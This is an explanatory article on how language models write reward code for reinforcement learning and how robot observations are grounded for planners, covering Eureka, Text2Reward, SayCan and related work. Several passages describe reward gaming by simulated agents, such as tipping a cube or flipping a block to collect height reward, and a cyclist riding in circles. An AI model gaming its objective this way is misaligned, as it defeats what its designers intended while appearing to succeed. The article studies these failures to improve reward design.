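# How Language Models Write Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning, and the Grounding Problem

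## Reward functions and the two sides of grounding

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, such as a robot's controller, learns by trial and error. After each action, the agent receives a number called the reward, and it adjusts its behavior to maximize the total reward over time. A reward function determines that number. Engineers have mostly written reward functions by hand, but since 2023 researchers have also used large language models to write them as short programs, and have trained simulated robots with those programs. This approach depends on grounding, which means connecting the model's words and code to the quantities a robot senses and the movements it can make.

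### A robot arm and a cube

In one example task, a robot arm with nine joints, two of them the fingers of a gripper, must lift a cube from a table. The cube's sides are 4 cm long, so its centre starts 2 cm above the table. The arm must raise the centre to 20 cm and hold it there.

The state is everything the simulator records at one moment, including joint angles and speeds, the cube's position and orientation, contact forces, and the height of the table. The observation is the part of the state that the agent receives. In *Basic Manipulation*, a documentation page for the robot simulator SAPIEN, the observation for a task of this kind is a row of 28 numbers that gives the positions and velocities of nine joints, the cube's position and orientation, and the offset between cube and hand. An action is one command to the joints. The policy is the rule that maps observations to actions, and training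 changes this rule.

*Survey on Large Language Model-Enhanced Reinforcement Learning* (Cao, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) uses the standard formal frame, the Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities with which actions lead from state to state, a reward function, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. The agent maximizes the return, r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, which is the discounted sum of rewards. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 a hundred steps from now counts for about 0.37. People who write rewards often forget that the return is a sum over time.

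### Sparse and dense rewards

The most faithful reward for the cube task is sparse. It is 1 at every step in which the cube's centre is between 19 and 21 cm above the table, and 0 otherwise. An untrained policy moves the joints more or less at random, so it earns a reward only if it happens to reach the cube, close the fingers around it and lift it. If that happens in one attempt in a million, the rest all score 0, whether they almost gripped the cube or never came near it. Faust, Francis and Mehta (2019) point out in *Evolving Rewards to Automate Reinforcement Learning* that an agent can also meet simple objectives in unwelcome ways. A simulated humanoid rewarded only for distance might run while flailing its arms, or roll along the ground.

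A dense reward also pays for partial progress. The code on the SAPIEN page has a reaching term and a lifting term, which together give

r = (1 − tanh(10d)) + max(0, h − 0.02) / 0.02

where d is the distance from hand to cube and h the height of the cube's centre above the table, both in metres. The function tanh climbs from 0 and levels off at 1. With the hand 30 cm away the reaching term is about 0.005, at 10 cm it is 0.24, and at 2 cm it is 0.80, so the agent has a slope to climb long before it touches anything. The lifting term then adds 1 for every 2 cm of height.

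This reward would work for lifting the cube as high as possible, but it is wrong for holding the cube at 20 cm. The lifting term is 9 at 20 cm and 29 at 60 cm, so the best policy carries the cube as high as the arm can reach. The agent can also earn reward without grasping the cube. Tipping it onto one edge raises its centre from 2 cm to 2.83 cm, which earns 0.41 per step. An agent that discovers this early may keep doing it, because letting go to attempt a real grasp lowers the reward before raising it.

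DeepMind (2020) describes an actual case much like this, in which a simulated robot arm had to stack a red Lego block on a blue one and was rewarded for the height of the red block's bottom face. The agent turned the red block over. According to a correction in a comment under the LessWrong post *Specification gaming*, the agent received a fixed reward once the bottom face was above 3 cm, with nothing extra for greater height. On either account, the reward depended on the height of the bottom face, which usually rises when a block is picked up, and the agent raised it without picking up the block. The documentation for MotrixLab's *Franka Lift Cube*, another simulated lifting task, describes a more guarded reward. Its lifting term gives a reward only if the cube is above 4 cm and the hand is within 5 cm of it. A 4 cm cube balanced on a corner has its centre at about 3.5 cm, so tipping it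 would earn nothing.

### Shaping that leaves the best policy alone

Reward shaping adds rewards for progress to the reward for completing the task. In a classic example of how this can go wrong, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding towards a goal but didn't penalize it for riding away. The agent rode in circles around the starting point. Klassen's lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016), illustrate the problem with small numbers, which can also be applied to the arm. Suppose each step gives a reward of −1 and finishing the task gives 100. Divide the approach into four stages: hand far away, hand near, fingers around the cube, cube gripped. Now add a reward of 3 for each move to a later stage. Moving forward one stage gives −1 + 3 = 2 and moving back gives −1, so the round trip yields a net reward of 1. Without discounting, an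 arm that moves back and forth for long enough accumulates more reward than one that finishes the task.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which bonuses are safe. Assign every state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and for each move from s to s′ add

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

If the four stages have potentials 0, 3, 6 and 9, and γ = 1, a forward move still earns −1 + 3 = 2, but a backward move now earns −1 − 3 = −4. The round trip totals −2, the same as without a bonus.

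The same cancellation happens on any path. Over T steps, the discounted bonuses add up to γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀), because every potential in between is added once and subtracted once. The starting potential does not depend on the policy, and the other term approaches zero as T grows if γ is below 1. Shaping of this form therefore changes the value of every policy from a given state by the same amount, so the policies keep their ranking. A policy is optimal with the bonus exactly when it is optimal without it, and Klassen notes that near-optimal policies also remain near-optimal. Ng and colleagues also proved that the bonus must take this form unless the designer knows more about the environment, because any other kind of bonus can make a worse policy optimal in some environment.

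The guarantee covers only the best possible policy, while real training stops at whatever policy it has reached. If the original reward describes the wrong task, shaping preserves the mistake. How much faster the agent learns depends on the choice of Φ. The ideal potential is the value of each state under the optimal policy. Nobody knows these values before solving the task, so designers approximate them by distance to the goal or by subgoals completed. The guarantee does not apply to the SAPIEN reward. Its reaching term rewards the agent for being near the cube at every step, so hovering beside it for 200 steps yields a total reward of almost 200. If the same expression were used as a potential, the whole approach would yield at most 1.

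### Reward and fitness

Once a designer is free to train on one thing and want another, the choice of reward becomes an optimization problem of its own. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) writes it as

R* ∈ argmax E[F(A(R))], with R ranging over the candidate rewards.

(F now denotes the fitness, not the shaping term.) The learning procedure A trains a policy on a reward function R, and F scores how that policy behaves. If the arm holds the cube properly in eight of ten trials, F is 0.8. Training involves chance, so the expectation E averages F over runs. The best reward function, R*, is the one whose trained policies have the highest average score. The amount of reward those policies collect doesn't matter, because multiplying R by 100 multiplies the return by 100 without improving the arm's behavior.

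Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009) showed in *Where Do Rewards Come From?* that using fitness itself as the reward can be a poor choice. Their agent lived for 75,000 steps in a six-by-six grid with food in one corner and water in another. Its fitness rose by one for each step in which it was not hungry. Drinking did not raise fitness directly, but a thirsty agent could not eat, and thirst returned with probability 0.1 at each step. Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 reward functions, each a set of four values for the four combinations of hunger and thirst. Many of them produced fitter agents than any reward based on eating alone, and every one of those penalized thirst. The best penalty was 0.04, and rewards that made quenched thirst too attractive produced agents that drank and seldom ate.

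In a second experiment, with 54,000 candidate rewards, boxes contained food only in the second half of the agent's life. The best reward made opening boxes worthwhile from the start, so the agent already had the skill when food arrived. A good reward need not match fitness, which expresses what the designer wants, because the reward has to account for how a particular agent learns in the time it has.

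### Finding a reward by hand and by search

Most designers look for R* by trial and error. They train a policy, watch it, add a term or change a weight, and train again. Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) surveyed 24 expert practitioners in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* and found that 92% had used trial and error to design their latest reward function.

Booth and colleagues gave 30 people with training or research experience in reinforcement learning an hour to write rewards for a version of the hunger-and-thirst grid. Sixteen submitted rewards whose optimal policy was not the intended one in at least some layouts. The most common cause was ranking states by how good they seemed, without considering how rewards accumulate. One participant gave 0.3 for each step spent hungry but not thirsty, which looks like a sensible reward for getting halfway, but the optimal policy under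 that reward is to stay at the water and drink forever.

Booth and colleagues also found that a reward that works well for one learning algorithm may be useless for another. One hand-written reward led to a cumulative score of 232,055 with DDQN and 107 with A2C, and a significant gap remained when they repeated the test with 30 more runs. In the formula, R* depends on A, so a designer who changes the algorithm may have to write a new reward.

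People had been trying to automate the search for reward functions for more than a decade before language models could help. Singh and colleagues searched exhaustively, which is possible when a reward consists of four numbers from a short list. Niekum (2010), in *Evolved Intrinsic Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, applied genetic programming to the same grid. This method varied a population of small reward programs over generations and selected them by the fitness of the agents they trained. The evolved programs beat the best reward from the exhaustive search. They also handled up to four irrelevant random inputs with little loss of speed.

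Faust and colleagues kept the terms of existing hand-written rewards fixed and searched only over their weights. Their system, AutoRL, trained up to 1,000 agents per task, a hundred at a time, and used the scores of finished agents to pick weights for the next. On the hardest task, humanoid walking, one algorithm performed 489% better with weights found this way than with learning settings found by a comparable search. But people still had to write the terms and choose the fitness measure used to compare agents. When the humanoid's task was to stand up, agents selected by the standard score repeatedly jumped and fell, while agents selected by height rose steadily to just above a kneel.

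### What grounding requires

Genetic search can work without any information about what its variables mean. It tries combinations and keeps what scores well, but needs more training runs because it lacks that information. A language model can use prior knowledge, for instance that a hand must close around a cube before lifting it, to propose a plausible reward at the first attempt. This knowledge helps only if the model can identify which variable represents the cube.

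In *Boosting Universal LLM Reward Design through Heuristic Reward Observation Space Evolution*, Heng, Zhao and colleagues (2025) define grounding in this setting as two requirements. The agent's perceptions must be understandable to the language model, and the code the model writes must be usable for controlling the agent.

The cube task can fail on the perception side before the model writes any code. If the model receives only the instruction to lift the cube and the 28 unlabelled numbers from the SAPIEN example, nothing in the row shows that number 20, counting from zero, is the cube's height. A reward for increasing number 19 would teach the arm to push the cube sideways across the table. Experience with similar robots is not enough to identify the numbers, because layouts differ. For a nine-jointed arm, number 27 is the vertical gap between cube and hand in SAPIEN's layout, but the first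 entry of the target position in MotrixLab's. Written descriptions help to the extent that they are correct, and MotrixLab's table gives radians, a unit of angle, for an entry that includes the cube's position.

Even if the model has understood all of this, its code can still fail. If the code refers to a variable that the simulator does not have, say cube_height, the program stops with an error. *Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) describes a system in which GPT-4 writes and revises reward code, and reports that first attempts do not always run. Errors that let the program run are harder to notice. If the simulator measures height from the floor and the table is 40 cm tall, a cube at rest has a height of 42 cm. The agent then receives a reward of 1 for any height above 20 cm at every step, whatever the arm does, and has nothing to learn from. If the code supplies distances in centimetres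 to the reaching term above, the term is about four billionths with the hand 1 cm from the cube, and its slope is too close to zero to guide the hand. Code with every name and unit correct can still teach the arm to overshoot, as the lifting term does. Actionable code therefore has to run, refer correctly to the environment, and give a signal from which a policy can learn the intended task. Heng and colleagues treat the choice of state variables and the operations on them, which they call the reward observation space, as the thing to be designed.

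Reading the code exposes only some of these faults, so designers test a reward by training on it. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* describes this process as a loop. The model proposes one or more reward functions from a task description and information about the environment, without seeing the benchmark's reference reward. Some methods then screen the candidates for errors. Reinforcement learning trains a policy on each remaining candidate, an evaluation scores the policies' behavior, and the method selects which rewards to keep. The model uses the evaluation results to revise those rewards in the next round.

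## Describing the environment to the model that writes the reward

The simulator stores the environment's state as arrays of numbers. A rigid object usually takes thirteen numbers: three for position, four for orientation, three for velocity and three for rotation rate. A robot adds a position and a speed for every joint, and contact sensors add forces and torques. In the tasks Ma and colleagues used to test Eureka, observations range from 4 numbers, for balancing a pole on a cart, to 446, for two robot hands that each throw an object to the other.

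### What the numbers leave out

Suppose the simulator reports the resting cube as

0.10, −0.05, 0.02, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0

Someone who knows the layout can read off that the cube is motionless and that its centre is 2 cm above the table. But the layout still leaves the cube's orientation ambiguous. The four numbers for orientation form a quaternion, which encodes an axis and an angle of rotation. One of the four, the scalar part, depends only on the angle, and some software puts it first while some puts it last. If it comes first, 1, 0, 0, 0 means that the cube has not turned at all. If it comes last, the same numbers mean that the cube is upside down, which hardly matters for a cube but would for a cup.

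Quaternions can also cause errors because reversing the sign of all four numbers leaves the orientation unchanged. Ma and colleagues print a reward that Eureka wrote for turning an object to a target orientation. The code multiplies the two quaternions number by number, adds up the products, subtracts 1, and takes half the absolute value as the error. For two identical quaternions the error is 0. If the simulator reports one of them with the opposite sign, the error is 1, the largest possible, and the orientation reward is exp(−20), about two billionths, even though the object is correctly oriented. The variable names, object_rot and goal_rot, are clear, but they don't indicate that the sign can differ.

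A position also needs a frame of reference. If the hand rotates above a resting cube, the cube's position stays the same in the frame of the room but changes in the frame of the hand. Units can vary within a single array. Of the arm's nine joint positions, seven are angles in radians and two, for the sliding fingers, are distances in metres. When the scene contains two cubes, the simulator stores two rows in the same format, and neither row shows which cube is the "cube A" in the instruction.

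### Source code and written documentation

The simulator's own source code is the cheapest description, because it already exists. Eureka's prompt includes the part of the code that assembles the observations. A script cuts this part out automatically, which lowers the cost, keeps the prompt within the model's length limit and hides other details of the simulator. For the cube, code of this kind would look roughly like this:

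```
cube_pos    = root_states[:, 0:3]
cube_rot    = root_states[:, 3:7]
cube_linvel = root_states[:, 7:10]
cube_angvel = root_states[:, 10:13]
```

The first colon selects all the environment copies that the simulator runs in parallel, and `0:3` selects numbers 0, 1 and 2. The code shows which numbers describe the cube and what each group represents. It doesn't give the units, the coordinate frame or the order of the quaternion's components unless a programmer added a comment. In the humanoid code that Ma and colleagues reproduce, the variables have names such as `potentials` and `inv_start_rot` and carry only type annotations, so the model has to work out the rest from the calculations.

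Long source code can also cause problems. *Text2Touch* (Field, Yang et al., 2025) used Eureka's method to teach a four-fingered hand with touch sensors to rotate objects. Its environment has over 70 variables, compared with about ten in Eureka's examples by the paper's count, and the models often wrote code with syntax errors or the wrong variable types. Field and colleagues kept the source code in the prompt and added a sample function header that lists every available variable with its type. With GPT-4o, the best reward then produced 5.46 full rotations per episode, up from 0.10 without the header. Results for o3-mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash also rose from almost no rotation to more than five rotations. Results for Llama 3.1 405B and DeepSeek-R1 were above five rotations with or without the header.

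All of these prompts also let the model scale a bonus for success and a penalty for ending the episode early. When Field and colleagues removed that option, none of the five models succeeded, with or without the header. A complete list of variables therefore helped some models write usable code, but it could not make up for a reward whose parts were badly out of proportion.

Someone who knows the environment can also explain its variables in words. In *LARG², Language-based Automatic Reward and Goal Generation*, Perez, Proux and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-3.5 a description of the scene and the robot, a statement of the task, and a function header with a short explanation of every parameter. The model wrote only the task-specific part of the reward, since the bonus for lifting and the penalty for using many actions were already written. In a related test, the model wrote functions that chose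 target positions for objects in 32 tasks, such as arranging three cubes in a right-angled triangle, and 87.5% of these functions passed validation. Most failures came from targets that the arm could not reach, even though the model had been given explanations of the variables.

Documentation remains an option when the source code is proprietary or the states come from a physical machine instead of a simulator. *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (Cardenoso and Caarls, 2025) presents LEARN-Opt, a system for such cases. Someone has to write plain-language descriptions of the controlled system and the goal, but LEARN-Opt needs no other input. Its best rewards performed as well as or better than Eureka's, but the average candidate failed, and Cardenoso and Caarls needed several runs to find the good ones.

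### Python classes in Text2Reward

Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Text2Reward*, combined the precision of code with the explanations of documentation. Their system used the March 2023 version of GPT-4. An expert who knows the environment first rewrites its state as a small hierarchy of Python classes. Shortened and reworded, the entry for the cube looks like this:

```
class Scene:
    cubeA: RigidObject          # the cube to lift
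    cube_half_size = 0.02       # metres

class RigidObject:
    pose: Pose
    velocity: array[3]
    def check_static() -> bool  # True if at rest

class Pose:
    p: array[3]                 # position
    q: array[4]                 # orientation (quaternion)
```

The height of the cube's centre is now `cubeA.pose.p[2]`, regardless of where the simulator stores it. A second cube is another `RigidObject` with its own name. This representation is particularly useful in Meta-World, a benchmark of tabletop tasks for a robot arm, because each observation also includes the measurements from the previous timestep, so it contains two positions for each object.

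Xie and colleagues argue that classes take up less space than a list of every attribute and that language models handle the format well because it appears in their training data. That data may also include similar reward code. *Discovering Temporal Structure* (2025), a survey of hierarchical reinforcement learning, points out that reward code for simulated robots is available on the internet, so it is reasonable to expect a model to produce variations on it.

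The expert describes each environment once and can reuse most of the description for other tasks. The reward function can't use anything the expert leaves out. The prompt that Xie and colleagues print gives the cube's size in metres but doesn't give the unit for velocity or the order of the quaternion's components.

The classes also contain helper functions. One inverts a pose, so that the reward can use the hand's position relative to the cube. Another returns a point cloud, an array of points on an object's surface, so that the reward can use the distance from the fingers to the nearest part of a swivel chair, which a single position would represent poorly. The function check_grasp reports whether the gripper is holding an object. This helps the model a lot, because detecting a grasp from raw contact forces is difficult, and the arm cannot get a reward that requires a grasp by tipping the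 cube onto its edge.

The prompt also lists what a manipulation reward usually contains: the distance from gripper to object, the difference between the object's current state and its goal, and a penalty on the robot's actions. It also recommends a reward in stages. Xie and colleagues call a reward "zero-shot" when the prompt contained no worked example, though it still included a good deal of expert advice.

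### What a worked example adds

In the other version of Text2Reward, the prompt includes one existing reward as an example. The system chooses it from a collection of instructions paired with tested reward code. It finds the stored instruction most like the new one using a sentence-embedding model, which converts sentences to vectors so that similar sentences lie close together. Xie and colleagues excluded the expert reward for the task itself.

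Their cube-lifting task shows what the example can contribute. The arm must raise the cube by 20 cm, so its centre must go from 2 cm to 22 cm. Without an example, GPT-4 wrote, apart from a small penalty for large actions,

r = −0.4d + 0.2g − 0.4|h − 0.2| + 0.1 max(0, h − 0.2)

where d is the distance from hand to cube, g is 1 if the gripper holds the cube and 0 otherwise, and h is the height of the cube's centre. This reward is highest when the centre is at 20 cm, which is 2 cm too low to count as success. GPT-4 had compared the required rise with the height of the centre, and had forgotten that the centre doesn't start at zero. The variable names were right and the code would run.

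With an example, GPT-4 subtracted half the cube's size and avoided the mistake. The code gives 1 − tanh(5d) for approaching the cube and 1 for grasping it. It rewards height only while the gripper holds the cube, and returns 5 once the cube is high enough and the arm is still. But its constants and variable names match, almost line for line, the expert reward for a related task, moving a cube to a given point. GPT-4's code for that task similarly resembles the expert reward for lifting. Each task seems to have served as the other's example, which would mean GPT-4 was mostly adapting an expert's solution.

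An example can also mislead the model. On a faucet-turning task, GPT-4 did better without one. The reward function it wrote from an example gave credit for turning the handle only while the gripper held it, whereas the one it wrote without an example let the robot push the handle from one side.

### How well Text2Reward worked

Xie and colleagues tested the system on 17 manipulation tasks, seven from the ManiSkill2 benchmark and ten from Meta-World. On 13 of them, policies trained on the generated rewards did about as well as policies trained on the experts' rewards, or better, in both success rate and speed of learning. On four, a generated reward beat the expert's on at least one of these measures. The comparison somewhat favoured the experts, because Xie and colleagues had tuned the training settings to the expert rewards and kept the same settings for the generated ones.

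Part of the success came from code's ability to express conditions. Xie and colleagues took the experts' rewards for six ManiSkill2 tasks and removed every if-statement, leaving plain sums of terms. These sums did about as well as the rewards GPT-4 wrote without an example on the three easier tasks, but failed on the three harder ones. A reward for opening a cabinet needs the handle's position, but it also needs to change when the robot goes from reaching for the handle to pulling it.

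The six locomotion tasks had no expert rewards for comparison. Hopper, a one-legged robot that moves in two dimensions, succeeded in 99 or 100 of 100 trials at each of moving forward, flipping forward and flipping backward. The four-legged Ant succeeded in 94 trials at moving forward, 98 at lying down and 95 at waving a leg. Xie and colleagues judged success by watching the videos. These figures deserve some caution, because the printed reward for the backward flip uses the absolute value of the foot joint's rate of rotation, and no term in it distinguishes a backward flip from a forward one.

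To see how often GPT-4 misread the classes, Xie and colleagues checked 100 generated rewards without an example and 100 with one, before any repair of errors. In the first group 13 failed and in the second 10. The most common mistake was to use an attribute that belonged to a different class, which accounted for six and four failures. Three and two more referred to attributes that did not exist. So the classes made most references correct but not all of them, at least for a model from early 2023. (Returning the error messages to the model removed nearly all of these failures.)

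Source code and classes are both still in use. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* compares six published methods, of which four give the model the full source code and two give it a Python abstraction like Text2Reward's. The choice may matter less with recent models, since including the source code did not clearly improve results.

### When there are no variables to name

All these descriptions depend on the environment having variables that represent meaningful quantities, such as the height of a cube. Text2Reward assumes that other software has already located the objects. A camera image contains only colour values, none of which directly gives the cube's height. A web page falls between these two cases because its HTML labels buttons and text boxes, but the labels differ between pages.

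Klissarov, Hjelm and colleagues (2024), in *On the Modeling Capabilities of Large Language Models for Sequential Decision Making*, compared reward code with ways of getting feedback from a model directly. Their most successful method shows the model two observations and asks which of them is closer to the goal. A second model then learns a reward r from many such answers, on the assumption that the probability of preferring observation o₁ to o₂ is

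e^r(o₁) / (e^r(o₁) + e^r(o₂)).

If two observations have rewards of 2 and 1, the first should win about 73% of comparisons between them. The agent trains on r, which takes the observation itself as input, so nobody has to name any variables.

Klissarov and colleagues tried the methods on web tasks presented as HTML, the games Wordle and NetHack presented as text, and Meta-World presented as images. Only the pairwise comparisons produced useful rewards in all four environments. On the web tasks, asking the model to score each page from 0 to 5 worked nearly as well. Reward code did well only where it had symbolic features to use. The evidence against code is weaker for the three text environments than for images, because the model is asked, in the printed prompts for them, to write code that would help make progress towards the goal, rather than a function that scores an observation.

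For Meta-World, Klissarov and colleagues also varied the help they gave the code-writing model. The numerical state in the table consists of proprioceptive observations, which are measurements from the robot rather than from a camera. The ranges are standard errors.

| Source of the reward | Observation | Additional help | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code by GPT-4o | Images | None | 0% ± 1% |
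| Code by GPT-4o | Images | Expert demonstration | 79% ± 7% |
| Code by Llama 3 70B | Numerical state | None | 0% ± 1% |
| Code by Llama 3 70B | Numerical state | Background knowledge of functions | 10% ± 3% |
| Code by GPT-4o | Numerical state | None | 5% ± 3% |
| Code by GPT-4o | Numerical state | Background knowledge of functions | 76% ± 6% |
| Comparisons by PaliGemma | Images | None | 72% ± 8% |

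The three highest success rates are too close together to rank, but adding background knowledge about the environment to the numerical state clearly helped GPT-4o, raising its success rate from 5% to 76%. Llama 3 70B gained much less from the same information, so the benefit of a good description also depends on the model's ability to turn it into a good reward.

PaliGemma, a small open vision-language model, reached a similar level without demonstrations or numerical state, but it didn't always interpret the images correctly. On one Meta-World task, sweeping an object into a hole, its comparisons at first led to a success rate of only 15%. Performance rose substantially after Klissarov and colleagues fine-tuned it on about 100 images captioned by GPT-4o. A learned reward is also hard to inspect. Anyone who reads the code for the lifting task can find the missing 2 cm, but a similar error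 in a neural network would show up only in the robot's behavior.

More recent work produces reward code that doesn't need a simulator's variables. *Beyond Pixels* (2026) describes FLORA, a system that converts video into motion flow, a representation of how things in the scene move. A language model writes a program that estimates progress from this flow, and a separate search adjusts the program's numerical parameters. The program serves as a potential in Ng, Harada and Russell's sense, so the bonus it produces should leave the best policy unchanged. FLORA learns from a small set of demonstrations, the kind of help that raised GPT-4o's code from 0% to 79% on images.

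*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* suggests that vision-language models may eventually supply reward values directly, without a program. They would still need more than images for some tasks. A robot that scratches a patient's arm has to control how hard it presses, and contact force is difficult to judge from video.

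## Turning an agent's observations into text for a planner

A language model that writes a reward function needs only one description of the environment, because the simulator supplies the current values each time the code runs. A language model acting as a planner chooses what the robot does next, so it needs a text description of the current situation at every decision. A program can also use this kind of text to compute rewards, by comparing a description of what the agent just did with a goal and rewarding a match.

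### From sensor reading to executable step

Suppose someone asks a kitchen robot to put an apple in a bowl. The bowl and a cup are on the table, and the cup hides half of the apple. The camera produces an image of perhaps 300,000 pixels, which an object detector reduces to a list of names, positions and confidence scores: bowl 0.95, cup 0.91, apple 0.62. A template turns the list into a sentence such as "You see a bowl and a cup." The language model reads the sentence and writes a plan, and other software converts each step into a command for the robot's controllers.

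Each link in this chain loses something. The detector misses objects it has no name for, and a confidence threshold of 0.8 also discards the apple. The sentence omits positions, so the planner cannot distinguish a cup 41 cm away from one 48 cm away. It also omits spatial relations unless the template includes them, so even with the apple listed, "a bowl, a cup and an apple" does not show that the hand has to reach around the cup. Objects inside closed cupboards never enter the chain. If someone moves the bowl while the robot reaches for the apple, the description is out of date. At the last link, a sensible step such as "slide the cup aside" is useless if the robot has no command for sliding.

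In this example, the model would probably send the robot to the fridge, where people often keep apples. The plan would be wrong even though every component worked as designed.

### Matching free text to permitted actions

Early work concentrated on turning a planner's text into actions the agent could execute. In *Language Models as Zero-Shot Planners*, Huang, Abbeel and colleagues (2022) asked GPT-3 and Codex, a related model trained on code, to plan household tasks in a simulator called VirtualHome. The simulator accepts 47,522 steps, each combining one of 42 basic actions with suitable objects. A model may instead write "microwave the chocolate milk", which the simulator can't parse, or "open TV" where it should write "switch on TV".

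Their solution compares phrases by meaning with a sentence-embedding model, the kind of model Text2Reward uses to find similar instructions. The planning model proposes several phrases for the next step. For each phrase â and each permitted action a, the system computes

score = similarity(â, a) + β · P(â)

where P is the average log probability that the planning model gives to the words of the phrase, and β sets how much this counts. The system takes the permitted action with the highest score and adds it to the prompt in place of the original phrase, so the model builds its next step on something the simulator can do. If even the best score is too low, the plan ends there.

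Huang and colleagues call a plan executable if the simulator can parse every step and every step satisfies its preconditions. A plan that takes milk from a closed fridge fails this test. An executable plan can still fail at its task, for example by only wandering around the house, so they also asked ten people whether each plan would complete its task. The results cover 88 tasks, and the executability figures are averages over seven simulated homes.

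| Source of the plan | Executable | Judged correct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (1.5 billion parameters), free text | 39% | 29% |
| GPT-3 (175 billion), free text | 8% | 78% |
| GPT-3, matched to permitted actions | 73% | 66% |
| Codex (12 billion), free text | 18% | 65% |
| Codex, matched to permitted actions | 79% | 55% |
| People | 100% | 70% |

GPT-2's plans ran fairly often because it tended to repeat the example in the prompt, which belonged to a different task. GPT-3 wrote better plans, but they almost never ran. Matching made most of them executable but lowered correctness by about 12 percentage points. Some phrases, such as brushing teeth with a toothbrush and toothpaste, combine several actions and have no single counterpart among the simulator's actions, and some plans ended too early. The human-written plans scored only 70% because their writers also had to use the simulator's restricted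 vocabulary.

The planner in these experiments received no observations. It wrote plans for an imagined home with one object of each kind, so it could not plan a task like stacking two plates to the right of a cup. A plan can therefore count as executable without being based on what the robot sees.

### Weighing each skill by its chance of success

*Do As I Can, Not As I Say* (Ahn, Brohan and colleagues, 2022) introduced SayCan, a system that connects the plan to the scene without describing the scene in words. SayCan controls a wheeled robot with one arm and a set of short skills, each with a label such as "pick up the sponge". The language model PaLM gives the probability that a label is the right next step for the instruction. A separate network, trained by reinforcement learning, uses the camera image to estimate the probability that the skill would succeed in the robot's current situation.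 SayCan multiplies the two probabilities and runs the skill with the highest product.

The second probability comes from the kind of sparse reward described earlier. If an episode ends with a reward of 1 for success or 0 for failure, without discounting, the expected return from a state equals the probability of success from that state.

Suppose the user has spilled a drink and the robot stands in a part of the kitchen where it can see an apple but no sponge. With invented numbers, the choice might look like this:

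| Skill | Right next step (language model) | Would succeed here (image) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up the sponge | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.025 |
| Find a sponge | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.270 |
| Go to the table | 0.15 | 0.95 | 0.143 |
| Pick up the apple | 0.01 | 0.90 | 0.009 |

The robot chooses "find a sponge" because that skill has the highest product of the two scores. Using the language model's scores alone, it would try to grasp a sponge that isn't there, and using the success estimates alone, it would go to the table for no reason. Once the sponge is in view, the success estimate for picking it up might rise to 0.85, which would give that skill the highest product. Vacuuming has no row because the robot has no such skill, though a language model might well suggest it for a spill.

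Ahn and colleagues tested SayCan on 101 instructions. In a mock kitchen, it chose a correct sequence of skills for 84% of them and completed 74%. In a real kitchen, the figures were 81% and 60%. Without the success estimates, the share planned correctly in the mock kitchen fell to 67%. The difference was largest for 11 instructions that depended on the current state, such as putting a can on the counter when the robot might already be holding it. SayCan planned seven of these correctly, and the language model alone planned two.

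When SayCan chooses a skill, it reduces the camera image to one success estimate per skill. An estimate of 0.05 for picking up a sponge could mean that the sponge is in another room, in a closed drawer or behind a bottle, and each case calls for a different response. The formula also assumes that a failed skill leaves progress on the task unchanged, although a failed grasp can knock the bottle over. After each skill, SayCan adds the skill's label to the prompt whether or not the skill worked, so only the success estimates for the next skills could indicate that something went wrong.

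### Replanning from the objects seen so far

SayCan also needs a complete list of skills before it starts, and the list grows with every new object. *LLM-Planner* (Song, Sadler and colleagues, 2022) has GPT-3 write the plan directly, as a sequence of subgoals such as "navigate to the potato" and "pick up the potato". A detector adds each object it recognizes to a list. If an action fails, or the robot has spent too long on one subgoal, the system gives GPT-3 the instruction, the completed subgoals and the list of objects, and asks for a new plan. If the robot has passed a fridge but hasn't found a potato, the new plan may start with opening the fridge.

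The list also gives GPT-3 the simulator's names for objects. If the instruction mentions a recycling bin that is labeled "garbage can" in the simulator, GPT-3 has to write "garbage can". The system therefore slightly raises the probability of words for objects on the list.

Song and colleagues tested LLM-Planner on ALFRED, a benchmark of simulated household tasks. With only the goal as an instruction, it completed 13.4% of test tasks in unfamiliar homes, compared with 11.6% when GPT-3 planned once and never revised. With step-by-step instructions, the gain was smaller, from 15.8% to 16.4%. On validation tasks in unfamiliar homes, LLM-Planner completed 15.4%, while a version of SayCan that was given information about every object in the home in advance completed 9.9%. SayCan also called the language model about 22 times per task, compared with 7 for LLM-Planner.

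These gains are modest, partly because many tasks failed even with a correct plan. On the validation tasks with only a goal, between 34% and 56% of the plans were correct, depending on how revised plans are counted, but the robot completed only 13% of the tasks. Most of the correct plans failed when the robot had to find and handle the objects. The description also omits where objects are and how they relate to each other. It includes only objects detected with more than 80% confidence, so the half-hidden apple would be missing. The published algorithm adds objects to the list but never removes them, so something the robot has moved or used up stays on it.

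### Choosing which facts to include

Listing everything, on the other hand, produces long descriptions, which take more compute to process and can distract the model from what matters. In one task from *Selective Perception* (Nottingham, Razeghi and colleagues, 2023), a robot rearranges objects on a grid with ten positions. A description that relates every position to every other needs 10 × 9 = 90 facts, of which only a few matter for a given move. With twenty positions, it would need 380.

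The BLINDER system learns which facts to include in the description that the planner reads. It starts with an empty description and adds one fact at a time. At each step, a small language model trained for this purpose estimates how useful the description would be with each remaining fact added. BLINDER adds the best one, and stops when no fact would improve the estimate. For training, usefulness means the probability that the planner chooses the same action as a human expert when it reads the description. In the computer game NetHack, 25 demonstrations with 148 decisions were enough, and a person recorded them in under an hour.

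On average, BLINDER removed 83% of the facts. Some of its choices look odd. When the task was to eat a nearby apple, it kept the apple's location but also the fact that the player owned a sling. A larger model that summarized the scene did worse, writing that the player had an apple when the apple was still on the ground. A planner that relies on this summary will skip picking it up.

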